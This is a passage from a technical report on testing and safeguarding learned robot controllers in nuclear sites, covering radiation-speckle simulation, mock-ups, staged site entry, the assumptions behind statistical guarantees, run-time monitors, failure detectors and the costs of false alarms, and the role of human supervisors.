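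Radiation is easier to simulate because physicists know how gamma rays interact with a camera. An earlier simulator of the Fukushima reactors only added random values to the picture. In *Gamma-ray Image Noise Generation Using Energy-Image Converter Based on Image Histogram*, Komatsu, Woo and colleagues calculated how much energy gamma rays would leave in each pixel during one frame. They then blurred the result slightly, because the specks in real images spread over several pixels, and added the marks left by video compression.

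To tune these steps, the team placed four fisheye cameras near a strong cobalt-60 source, at dose rates from 104 to 501 grays an hour. A fisheye lens leaves the corners of the picture black, so the corners recorded only speckle. The team adjusted the simulation settings until the simulated speckle had the same spread of brightness as the real speckle from one camera. They could then add speckle to any clean picture without another irradiation test.

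The method so far covers only greyscale pictures and one camera model. It also leaves out gradual damage, although cameras in related tests failed completely after 141 to 224 grays. Caesium-137 produces more speckle than cobalt-60 for the same dose (Section 2), so engineers preparing for Fukushima would also want to check the simulated pictures against pictures taken near a caesium source.

If the robot uses radiation dose to plan its route, the simulation also needs to include its radiation sensors. Chiou and colleagues point to software that adds radiation sources and detectors to Gazebo, the simulator the York glovebox team used.

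### Mock-ups, irradiated cameras and staged entry

A mock-up lets a robot make physical contact with real objects, which a simulator cannot do. In Naraha, near the Fukushima Daiichi plant, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency has full-size copies of the plant's stairs for operators to practise on. A mock-up can also include grease, steam, loose cables and bad lighting. Builders can use non-radioactive materials so that people can walk in and reset it after a failure.

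How well a test in a mock-up predicts a robot's performance at the real site depends on what the builders knew about the site. They can cast lumps of metal and ceramic to stand in for melted fuel, but TEPCO has retrieved only about 0.9 grams of the real material to compare them with. If the people who trained the controller also build the mock-up, they are likely to leave the same conditions out of both the training data and the mock-up. A separate team should therefore build it and include some conditions that the developers do not know about.

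Testing a second copy of the robot is also useful. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) includes tests at robot stations that supplied none of the final training data for the task, with the object layout unchanged. For a glovebox robot, this would show whether the controller had learned the task or the quirks of one glovebox.

A mock-up has no radiation, so engineers can irradiate a camera separately, record its pictures and feed them to the controller. This tests whether the controller can still, for example, recognise a can through real radiation speckle. But the next recorded picture is the same whether the controller steers left or right, so the replay cannot show one small error leading to a larger one.

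Engineers can get closer to real conditions by running the robot in the mock-up and adding speckle to its live pictures with a method like Komatsu's, so that its mistakes affect the rest of the task. They could also freeze or darken one camera's picture partway through a grasp to imitate a camera failure. Neither test covers radiation damage to the robot's other electronics, which needs a separate test.

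The last test is the site itself, and a team can enter it in stages:

1. An operator drives the robot remotely while the learned controller receives the same readings and only proposes movements. Engineers compare its proposals with what the operator did.
2. The controller drives in an area from which people can retrieve the robot, with an operator ready to take over.
3. The controller goes further in, one area at a time, and the team reviews the record before each move.

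The first stage puts nothing at risk and helps to estimate q, because it shows how often the site's pictures differ from the training pictures. But like a replay, it doesn't show what would happen after the controller's own mistakes. At the second stage, the team should test the retreat first. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on inspection drones for mines that concentrated on this retreat, in which a drone that loses its signal has to retrace its path and land safely.

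Staged entry cannot provide the number of trials given in Section 7, and its record covers only the area the robot visited. It can limit the harm from unexpected conditions, as long as the robot can still be recovered at each stage and does not block the only way in.

### What mathematical guarantees assume

Some methods come with proofs, and suppliers may quote them. Each proof depends on a condition that a damaged site can break.

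**Reweighting** corrects a test record for a different mix of conditions. Suppose engineers ran 900 trials in good light, with 9 failures, and 100 in dim light, with 8 failures. The overall failure rate was 1.7%. If half the work at the site will be in dim light, each dim trial should count more, by the ratio

weight = share at the site ÷ share in the tests

The weight is 5 for dim light (0.5 ÷ 0.1) and about 0.56 for good light (0.5 ÷ 0.9). The corrected failure rate is 4.5%. This estimate depends heavily on the 100 dim trials, and the true failure rate in dim light could be from 4% to 15%.

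The calculation works only if the engineers know the mix of conditions at the site and the tests included all of them. If the site has smoke and the tests had none, calculating the weight for smoke requires dividing by zero, and no other calculation can recover the missing information from the test results.

**Conformal prediction** puts a limit on an error without assuming that errors follow a bell curve. Suppose a camera system has to locate the frame inside a glovebox. Engineers measure its error 99 times and sort the results from smallest to largest. If the 95th is 8 mm, the next error has at least a 95% chance of being 8 mm or less, because it is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible places in the sorted list.

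That reasoning holds only if the 99 measurements and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. If the lens has browned since the engineers took their measurements, the next error is more likely to be near the top of the list and the guarantee no longer applies. More advanced versions can allow for a shift, but they typically need either the weights described above or a limit on the shift's size. Even without a shift, the 95% is an average over all situations. The system could be right nearly every time with upright cans and much less often with cans lying on their sides.

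**Network verification** proves a statement about every input in a set that engineers define. For example, a proof might show that changing each pixel of a certain picture by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 moves the commanded position by no more than 2 mm. Such a proof is stronger evidence than any number of trials because it covers every picture in the set.

Radiation speckle falls outside that set because it can turn a pixel from 40 to 255, a change of 215 levels. Engineers could define a set in which any 50 pixels may take any value, but the proof would be much harder to compute and wouldn't cover images with more than 50 specks. Farrell and colleagues list scale among the main unsolved problems, along with the difficulty of stating the desired property at all. For example, nobody can prove that a network will never mistake a battery for a pipe, because there is no formula that picks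 out every possible picture of a battery.

They also warn that operating outside the assumed conditions can invalidate earlier verification. In practice, these methods suit small, well-defined parts of the system. A safety case that uses one should specify the measurement that will show whether the method's assumed conditions still hold.

### Whether broader training solves the problem

Supporters of learned control argue, with good reason, that training the controller on more varied conditions would solve much of this problem, because fewer conditions would be new to it. The walking robot in Section 5 learned on rigid ground and then crossed mud, which suggests that a controller can also cope with conditions its training never included.

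Ding and colleagues provide some of the strongest recent evidence. They covered random parts of the training pictures with shapes, left about half of the examples untouched, and trained the controller to produce the correct movements in both cases. None of the shapes resembled the new backgrounds used in the tests. In simulation, success with unfamiliar backgrounds rose from 8% to 58%, and success in ordinary conditions also rose slightly. On a real robot with two arms, average success under four kinds of visual change rose from 15% to 68%, in a study of 1,500 trials.

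Adding training data for difficult conditions also helps. When Majumdar and colleagues added examples from the three conditions with the worst predicted performance, success rates rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions and two- to fivefold in some others for which they had collected no new data. Adelard suggests including accident conditions and sensor failures in the training data, and making dangerous cases more common there than they are in real life.

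These gains are large, but a 68% success rate outside the tested conditions is still far from reliable. Using the formula from earlier in this section, with p at 0.1% and q at 2%, raising that success rate from 15% to 68% lowers the overall failure rate from 1.8% to 0.74%, which is still about seven times the failure rate in testing.

Training on varied pictures may also fail to help with faults that the pictures do not show. Cui and colleagues compared two versions of one model, one with extra training on altered scenes. When the fixed camera was moved, the extra training raised success from 59% to 79%. When the arm's calibration was wrong, the two versions performed about equally, at 67% and 66%.

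With the bad calibration, a different design did better than more training. One model in the same study gave the arm a position to reach instead of a small step to take, and it succeeded 97% of the time. Cui and colleagues suggest that a fixed target lets the arm keep correcting the remaining error, while errors in a series of steps can add up. Engineers facing worn joints or a dragging cable should therefore consider how the controller issues its commands before they pay for more data.

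Very broad training also makes it harder to know which conditions the controller has been trained for. An engineer who varied the friction from 0.2 to 0.8 during training knows that 0.15 is outside the range, but someone who buys a general model trained on millions of pictures usually can't find out whether any of them showed steam, speckle or corroded pipe. The buyer can therefore treat a condition as covered only after someone has tested it on the robot that will do the work.

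## Watching the controller at work and stopping it safely

No test programme can cover every condition in a wrecked reactor or a sealed canister, so a site also needs a way to limit the harm when a learned controller goes wrong. The usual approach is to pair the controller, which works out how to do the job, with a simpler run-time monitor that can change or refuse its commands. The monitor enforces a few limits that engineers can write down and check, such as a top speed, a maximum force or a minimum distance from the window.

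### One movement in a glovebox

Suppose an arm carrying a can must clear the frame from Section 6 by at least 60 mm. The controller reads the camera images and proposes the gripper's next position twenty times a second. The other numbers here are invented.

1. Software checks the inputs. The pictures are fresh, and the light level is within the tested range.
2. The controller proposes a step of 12 mm, which works out at 240 mm a second. The limit is 100, so the monitor shortens the step to 5 mm.
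3. Even the shorter step would bring the can within 57 mm of the frame. The monitor refuses it, and the arm stays where it is.
4. The picture has hardly changed, so the controller proposes nearly the same step again. After ten refusals, or half a second, a programmed fallback takes over. It backs the arm along the path it came by and alerts an operator.

Without the fourth step, the arm could hang beside the frame indefinitely, obeying every limit and getting nothing done.

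Adelard sorts monitors into three groups. Environment monitors check the inputs, as in step 1, and behaviour monitors check the outputs, as in steps 2 and 3. Health monitors check the controller's internal numbers for signs of trouble. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) set out an earlier version of this design for Dstl, Britain's defence research laboratory, and listed reasons to doubt that each monitor works.

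Adelard also distinguishes the region where the system is safe from the region where it is effective. Any movement may be safe in the middle of the glovebox, but a controller that was not trained with cans lying on their sides may fail to handle them there, though without causing harm. Near the window, the robot may work well but be too close to the window to be safe. The robot should normally work where the two regions overlap, but engineers often cannot define the edge of the effective region precisely.

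Tighter limits are easier to check, but they take away some of the freedom that made a learned controller attractive. For slow work, conventional software can instead simulate a whole planned movement and reject it before the arm moves.

None of these limits would stop the arm from putting a battery in the bin for metal pipe, because that movement can be slow, gentle and well clear of the glass.

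### Safe-ROS

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes such a monitor, built for a small four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear waste stores. The monitor's only rule is that the robot must stop immediately if an obstacle is within 5 cm. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot by sending speed commands to the wheels through a small program. This program normally forwards the commands unchanged, but sends zero speed when the monitor requests a stop.

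The researchers used software to prove that whenever the monitor registers that the robot is too close, it later registers that the robot has stopped, and that the small program sends only zero-speed commands while a stop request is in force. These proofs cover every case in the researchers' models of the two programs, which testing could not do. They do not cover the laser scanner, the messages between computers or the brakes.

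The first proof also says only that the robot stops *eventually*, because the proof tool could not handle explicit times. A robot's stopping distance is

d = vτ + v²/2a

where v is its speed, τ the delay before it brakes and a its deceleration. At half a metre a second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs 17.5 cm. It would hit the obstacle while satisfying the proof. With those brakes, the 5 cm rule works only below about 0.23 metres a second. The published code also compares 5 cm with the shortest distance in the scan data, so anyone reusing it should check whether that distance starts at the scanner or at the robot's edge.

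In a simulated waste store, the monitor stopped the robot so often that the team had to adjust the navigation software to plan wider routes. The monitor still intervened several times after that. In a laboratory, the team moved cones and barrels into the robot's path, sometimes while it was driving, and the robot stopped every time.

Benjumea and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The monitor and the navigation software shared a scanner and a computer, so one fault could disable both, although the design allows for separate hardware. The tests also used conventional navigation software, so they do not show how well the monitor would work with a learned controller.

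A monitor needs its own reliability figure. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023) requires a guard or control system to meet whatever probability the hazard analysis sets. Suppose an arm heads for the window 50 times a year, and every approach the monitor misses breaches the glovebox. To keep the yearly chance of a breach below 1 in 125, one of the limits from Section 6's example, the monitor could fail on no more than about one approach in 6,250. Showing that would take about 18,700 tests without a failure, which is realistic for a simple stop circuit.

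### Detecting a task that is going wrong

Fixed limits miss many failures, so researchers have built detectors that estimate whether something is wrong. A novelty detector measures how far the current inputs are from the training data, while a failure detector estimates whether the current attempt will fail. Both produce a score several times a second, and someone has to choose what score triggers an alarm.

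Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained detectors only on successful runs, because a robot can fail in too many ways to collect examples of them all. One simulated robot that only had to put a square part on a peg failed by dropping the part early or late, leaving it tilted, or never picking it up.

The alarm level changes during the task, because some stages, such as closing the gripper, naturally produce higher scores. The detector raises an alarm when

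sₜ > μₜ + hₜ

where sₜ is the score at time t, μₜ is the average score of successful runs at that time, and hₜ is an allowance. Engineers set the allowance by conformal prediction (Section 8), using successful runs that they kept out of the training data. In simplified form, the error they measure is how far each run rose above the average at its worst moment. At the 95% level, a new successful run has at most a 5% chance of setting off the alarm at any point.

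This guarantee covers false alarms only. It says nothing about how many failures the detector will catch, because the calculation uses no failures.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, trained their detector on failed runs as well as successful ones. It uses a model that predicts what should happen next, given the robot's commands. This matters because the same image can be normal at one point in a task and a sign of failure at another. A can on the table is normal before a grasp, but if it is still there after the arm has tried to lift it, the grasp missed. On real robots, a version of the detector that judged each moment separately did little better than guessing.

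Both studies report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs left alone. Guessing scores 50%.

| Study | Tasks | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Simulated | About 76% |
| Xu and colleagues | Two towel tasks on real robots | About 74% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Simulated, averaging 253 steps | 94% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Simulated, averaging 1,484 steps | 80% |
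| Zhang and colleagues | Simulated, averaging 8,557 steps | 78% |

These figures are somewhat better than a site should expect, because a site has to choose its scoring method and alarm setting beforehand. Xu and colleagues averaged the best of several scoring methods in each test, and Zhang and colleagues reported the alarm setting that turned out best. The decline in the last three rows also suggests caution about emptying a whole canister in one run, though the tasks differed in more than length.

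A correct alarm can still come too late. One older method that Xu and colleagues tested took 1.45 seconds to calculate each score, during which an arm moving at 100 mm a second travels 145 mm. It usually raised the alarm after a successful run would have finished. Their best method took about 0.04 seconds. *FailureSpot* (2026) evaluates its detector moment by moment and reports when the alarm came, which is more useful to a buyer than a single result per run.

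### What false alarms cost

If 5% of an arm's tasks would fail and the monitor catches 90% of those failures in time, only 0.5% of tasks end in an uncaught failure, a tenfold reduction. But if the monitor also halts 10% of the tasks that would have succeeded, most of its halts are false alarms, because those tasks are far more common.

The table shows this for 1,000 tasks. The other rows use three of the measured accuracies and assume that each detector is equally accurate on failing and sound tasks.

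| Monitor | Failures caught | Failures missed | Sound tasks halted | Share of halts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, halts 10% of sound tasks | 45 | 5 | 95 | 68% |
| 94% accurate at both | 47 | 3 | 57 | 55% |
| 78% accurate at both | 39 | 11 | 209 | 84% |
| 74% accurate at both | 37 | 13 | 247 | 87% |

If an operator needs ten minutes to look into each halt, the first monitor's halts take about 23 hours of operator time per 1,000 tasks. Doing all the tasks by remote control, at five minutes each, would take 83 hours, so the site still saves a good deal of time. The last monitor's halts take 47 hours, which is more than half the time remote control would need. This weakens the argument in Section 5 that learned control would relieve a shortage of operators.

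Some halts also require someone to go to the cabinet. If one in 50 does, the first monitor causes about three entries per 1,000 tasks, two of them unnecessary. *Regulating Safety and Security in Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck and Farrell, 2020) describes workshops with Britain's nuclear regulator at which participants raised the same problem.

The first monitor halts the robot 140 times to catch 45 failures, so it is worth having if an uncaught failure does more than about three times the harm of a halt. A cracked window easily does that much harm, but a can placed slightly crooked does not. A site could therefore set a sensitive alarm for the few movements that could breach containment and a less sensitive one for the rest.

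### Why detectors struggle when they matter most

The conditions that make a controller fail can also make its failure detector unreliable. Engineers set the alarm level using runs in familiar conditions, and the guarantee on false alarms holds only if new runs resemble the earlier ones. Many detectors also rely on the controller's internal values. If speckle in the camera image makes the controller mistake a shadow for a can, those values may look normal, and the detector may miss the mistake.

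Detectors can miss failures or raise false alarms. Xu and colleagues gave real robots a crumpled towel or one of an unfamiliar colour, and kept the alarm levels from normal conditions. Some detectors then marked nearly every run as a failure, including the successful ones. The alarms had some basis, since the successful runs were often slow and jerky, but an operator would soon have switched the detector off.

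*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier failure detector, SAFE, on real robots faced with clutter, new objects and different lighting. It measured performance by F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct. With one controller, SAFE's F1 score averaged 0.41 across nine alarm settings. A detector that raised an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half the runs failed.

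The researchers then added runs with stray objects and reworded instructions to the data used to train the detector and set its alarm level. This raised the score to 0.54, still below the score for always announcing failure. With a second controller, the change also raised the score, from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for always announcing failure. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may still do badly in conditions unlike those in the added runs, and that their method does not restore the mathematical guarantee.

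A browned lens could make more tasks fail and also make the detector miss more of the failures. If the share of failing tasks rose from 5% to 50%, and the share of failures that the detector catches fell from 90% to 60%, uncaught failures would rise from 0.5% of tasks to 20%, a fortyfold increase.

Adelard advises sites not to rely heavily on monitors to detect unfamiliar inputs, and warns that a network's "confidence" is not a probability. Checks that use a different sensor are more worthwhile. If a 2 kg can slips out of the gripper, the load on the wrist drops by about 20 newtons, whatever the cameras show. A light meter can detect a failed lamp. Adelard also suggests changing the surroundings to suit the controller, such as by installing more lamps, which is practical in a glovebox but seldom possible in a reactor.

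### Where stopping is wrong

A monitor's usefulness depends on the response that follows its alarm. Stopping is not always safe (Section 1), as Benjumea and colleagues also note, so engineers have to choose a response for each place before the robot goes in. The responses below follow from the hazards described in earlier sections, and a site would have to test them on its own equipment.

An arm holding a waste container can usually stop safely, provided its brakes and gripper stay closed when the power fails. A gripper that needs power to hold on would drop the container. If the arm is already pressing on the glass, stopping would leave the force in place, so the arm should back off the way it came until the force falls, then hold. Putting the container down is risky if a failed camera triggered the alarm, because the arm can't detect what is underneath.

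A robot in a narrow reactor opening should retreat instead of blocking the way in, so it must be able to reverse along its stored route without an outside signal. If its motors fail, its wheels or tracks should turn freely so that people can pull it out by its cable. A parking brake that locks when the power fails could leave the robot stuck in the only entrance, although such a brake is sensible on a slope.

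A dose limit can also stop a robot in the wrong place. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a monitor for a robot that patrols a nuclear store. The robot slows down above one dose rate, and above a higher one it halts and waits for retrieval. Halting keeps it from driving further into the radiation, but leaves it where the rate is already high. At 80 grays an hour, the corrected figure for Fukushima's Unit 2, electronics rated for 200 grays would reach their limit in two and a half hours. Slowing down also adds to the dose, because the robot takes longer to cross the area. Turning back would usually be better in both cases.

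A robot in methane needs to turn back at one gas concentration and cut its power at a higher one, as described in Section 3. A zero-speed command like the one in Safe-ROS is not enough, because it leaves the circuits live.

**A robot beside a suspect device** should normally freeze if it has not yet touched anything. Automatic retreat, which is right in the reactor opening, could drag a cable or gripper across the package. Once the arm is holding part of the device, letting go may be as dangerous as pulling. No general rule covers this case, so a learned controller should not make contact unless a technician has approved that specific movement and decided what the arm will do if the link fails. The robot's attempts to reconnect could also be dangerous because they involve transmitting by radio.

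These responses conflict, so a robot that moves between jobs needs a different fallback for each job. Staff should check the fallback setting before every mission.

### Updating the odds during a mission

Some decisions depend on how a mission has gone so far. An arm that has dropped the same can twice might try again, skip the can or call for help, and estimates made before the mission may no longer be the best basis for that choice.

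Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, present a way to update such estimates as the robot works. For events that happen fairly often, such as a failed attempt, the new estimate of the rate is

λ = (t₀λ₀ + n) ÷ (t₀ + t)

Here λ₀ is the rate engineers expected, t₀ is the number of hours of experience they think that estimate is worth, and n is the number of events in t hours of the mission.

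Suppose engineers expected an arm to drop 2 cans an hour, and it drops 5 in the first hour. If they give their expectation the same weight as 10 hours of evidence, the new estimate is 25 drops ÷ 11 hours, or about 2.3 an hour. If they give it the weight of only 1 hour, the estimate is 3.5. Zhao and colleagues keep the whole range instead of choosing one figure. If the site allows at most 3 drops an hour, the arm should stop, because the range extends above that limit.

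This approach does not work for catastrophic failures, because waiting for several to occur is not acceptable. For these, the method uses partial prior beliefs and the time that has passed without a catastrophic failure, much like the conservative calculations in Section 7.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated underwater robot inspecting six chains that anchor floating wind turbines. Where marine growth hid a chain, the robot could clean it with a water jet. Before each attempt, software compared plans for the remaining chains. It rejected any plan that had more than a 5% chance of catastrophic damage or needed more energy than the robot had left, then chose one that cleaned as many chains as possible. At the third chain, all eight plans were acceptable at first. Seven remained after one failed attempt and five after two, and the third attempt succeeded. At another chain, the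 robot gave up and moved on.

Only the estimates change during the mission, so the controller can stay frozen, as Section 6 recommends. The method would suit decisions about retrying a grasp or turning back while enough battery remains. Its main weakness is that it can update only the risks that engineers put in the model. It also was not tested at sea. A 5% chance of catastrophe might be tolerable for a robot working alone underwater but not for one in a glovebox.

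### What a human supervisor can do

Most fallbacks end with a person taking over. Adelard describes three ways of involving one: the system acts only when someone tells it to, someone approves each key decision, or someone watches and steps in when needed. Adelard considers approving each key decision the most realistic option for nuclear sites. Watching and stepping in is the hardest for the operator, who has to notice a problem, understand it and act before it does harm.

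A wrongly sorted battery is harder to spot than a dropped can (Section 6), and a poor view makes both harder to see. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin note that gloveboxes often have small or clouded windows, and that adding cameras does not always solve the problem. They suggest moving a camera to a clearer position and agreeing on ways to judge distance when the view is poor. They also want operators to be able to report errors to the robot, since people are often better than the robot at spotting them.

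**Taking over in time.** If D is the distance to the hazard, s the distance the arm needs to stop and T the time the operator needs to react, the arm's speed must not exceed

v = (D − s) ÷ T

If a hazard is 300 mm away, the robot needs 30 mm to stop and the operator needs 5 seconds to respond, the robot can move at no more than 54 mm per second. A 2-second radio delay lowers that limit to 39 mm per second. The 5 seconds is an assumption, and a site should measure its own figure in a mock-up, with operators who have been watching uneventful work for an hour and do not know when the fault will come. The remote operators in Section 4 had less than a second to correct a slipping grip, so software has to respond to that fault before the operator does.

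Adelard warns that operators may go on trusting a system that was reliable at first, even after a worn sensor or a change in the work has made it less reliable. Luckcuck and Farrell report that participants in the regulator's workshops also worried about complacency. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin note the opposite problem, that too many false alarms lead people to ignore reports altogether. With the first monitor in the table, two alarms out of three are false. If the operator comes to dismiss one genuine alarm in five, uncaught failures rise from 0.5% of tasks to 1.4%.

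Adelard says operators need to be able to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools. But if the learned controller does all the routine work, they practise only when something has gone wrong. A site that bought the controller because it was short of trained operators will depend on those few people whenever the controller halts. Regular sessions of remote operation would keep them in practice, but would take up some of the time the controller saves.

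Adelard also warns that organisations sometimes put a person in the loop as a "liability sink", someone to take the blame for faults they had no realistic chance of catching. A site can guard against this by testing the operator's role like any other safeguard. It can introduce 100 known faults in a mock-up, without warning, and count how many of the faults operators stop in time. If they stop 60, the safety case should assume that operators will miss about 40% of such faults, and engineers have to deal with those another way. The system should also record what was on the operator's screen, so that investigators can tell whether a missed fault was visible.
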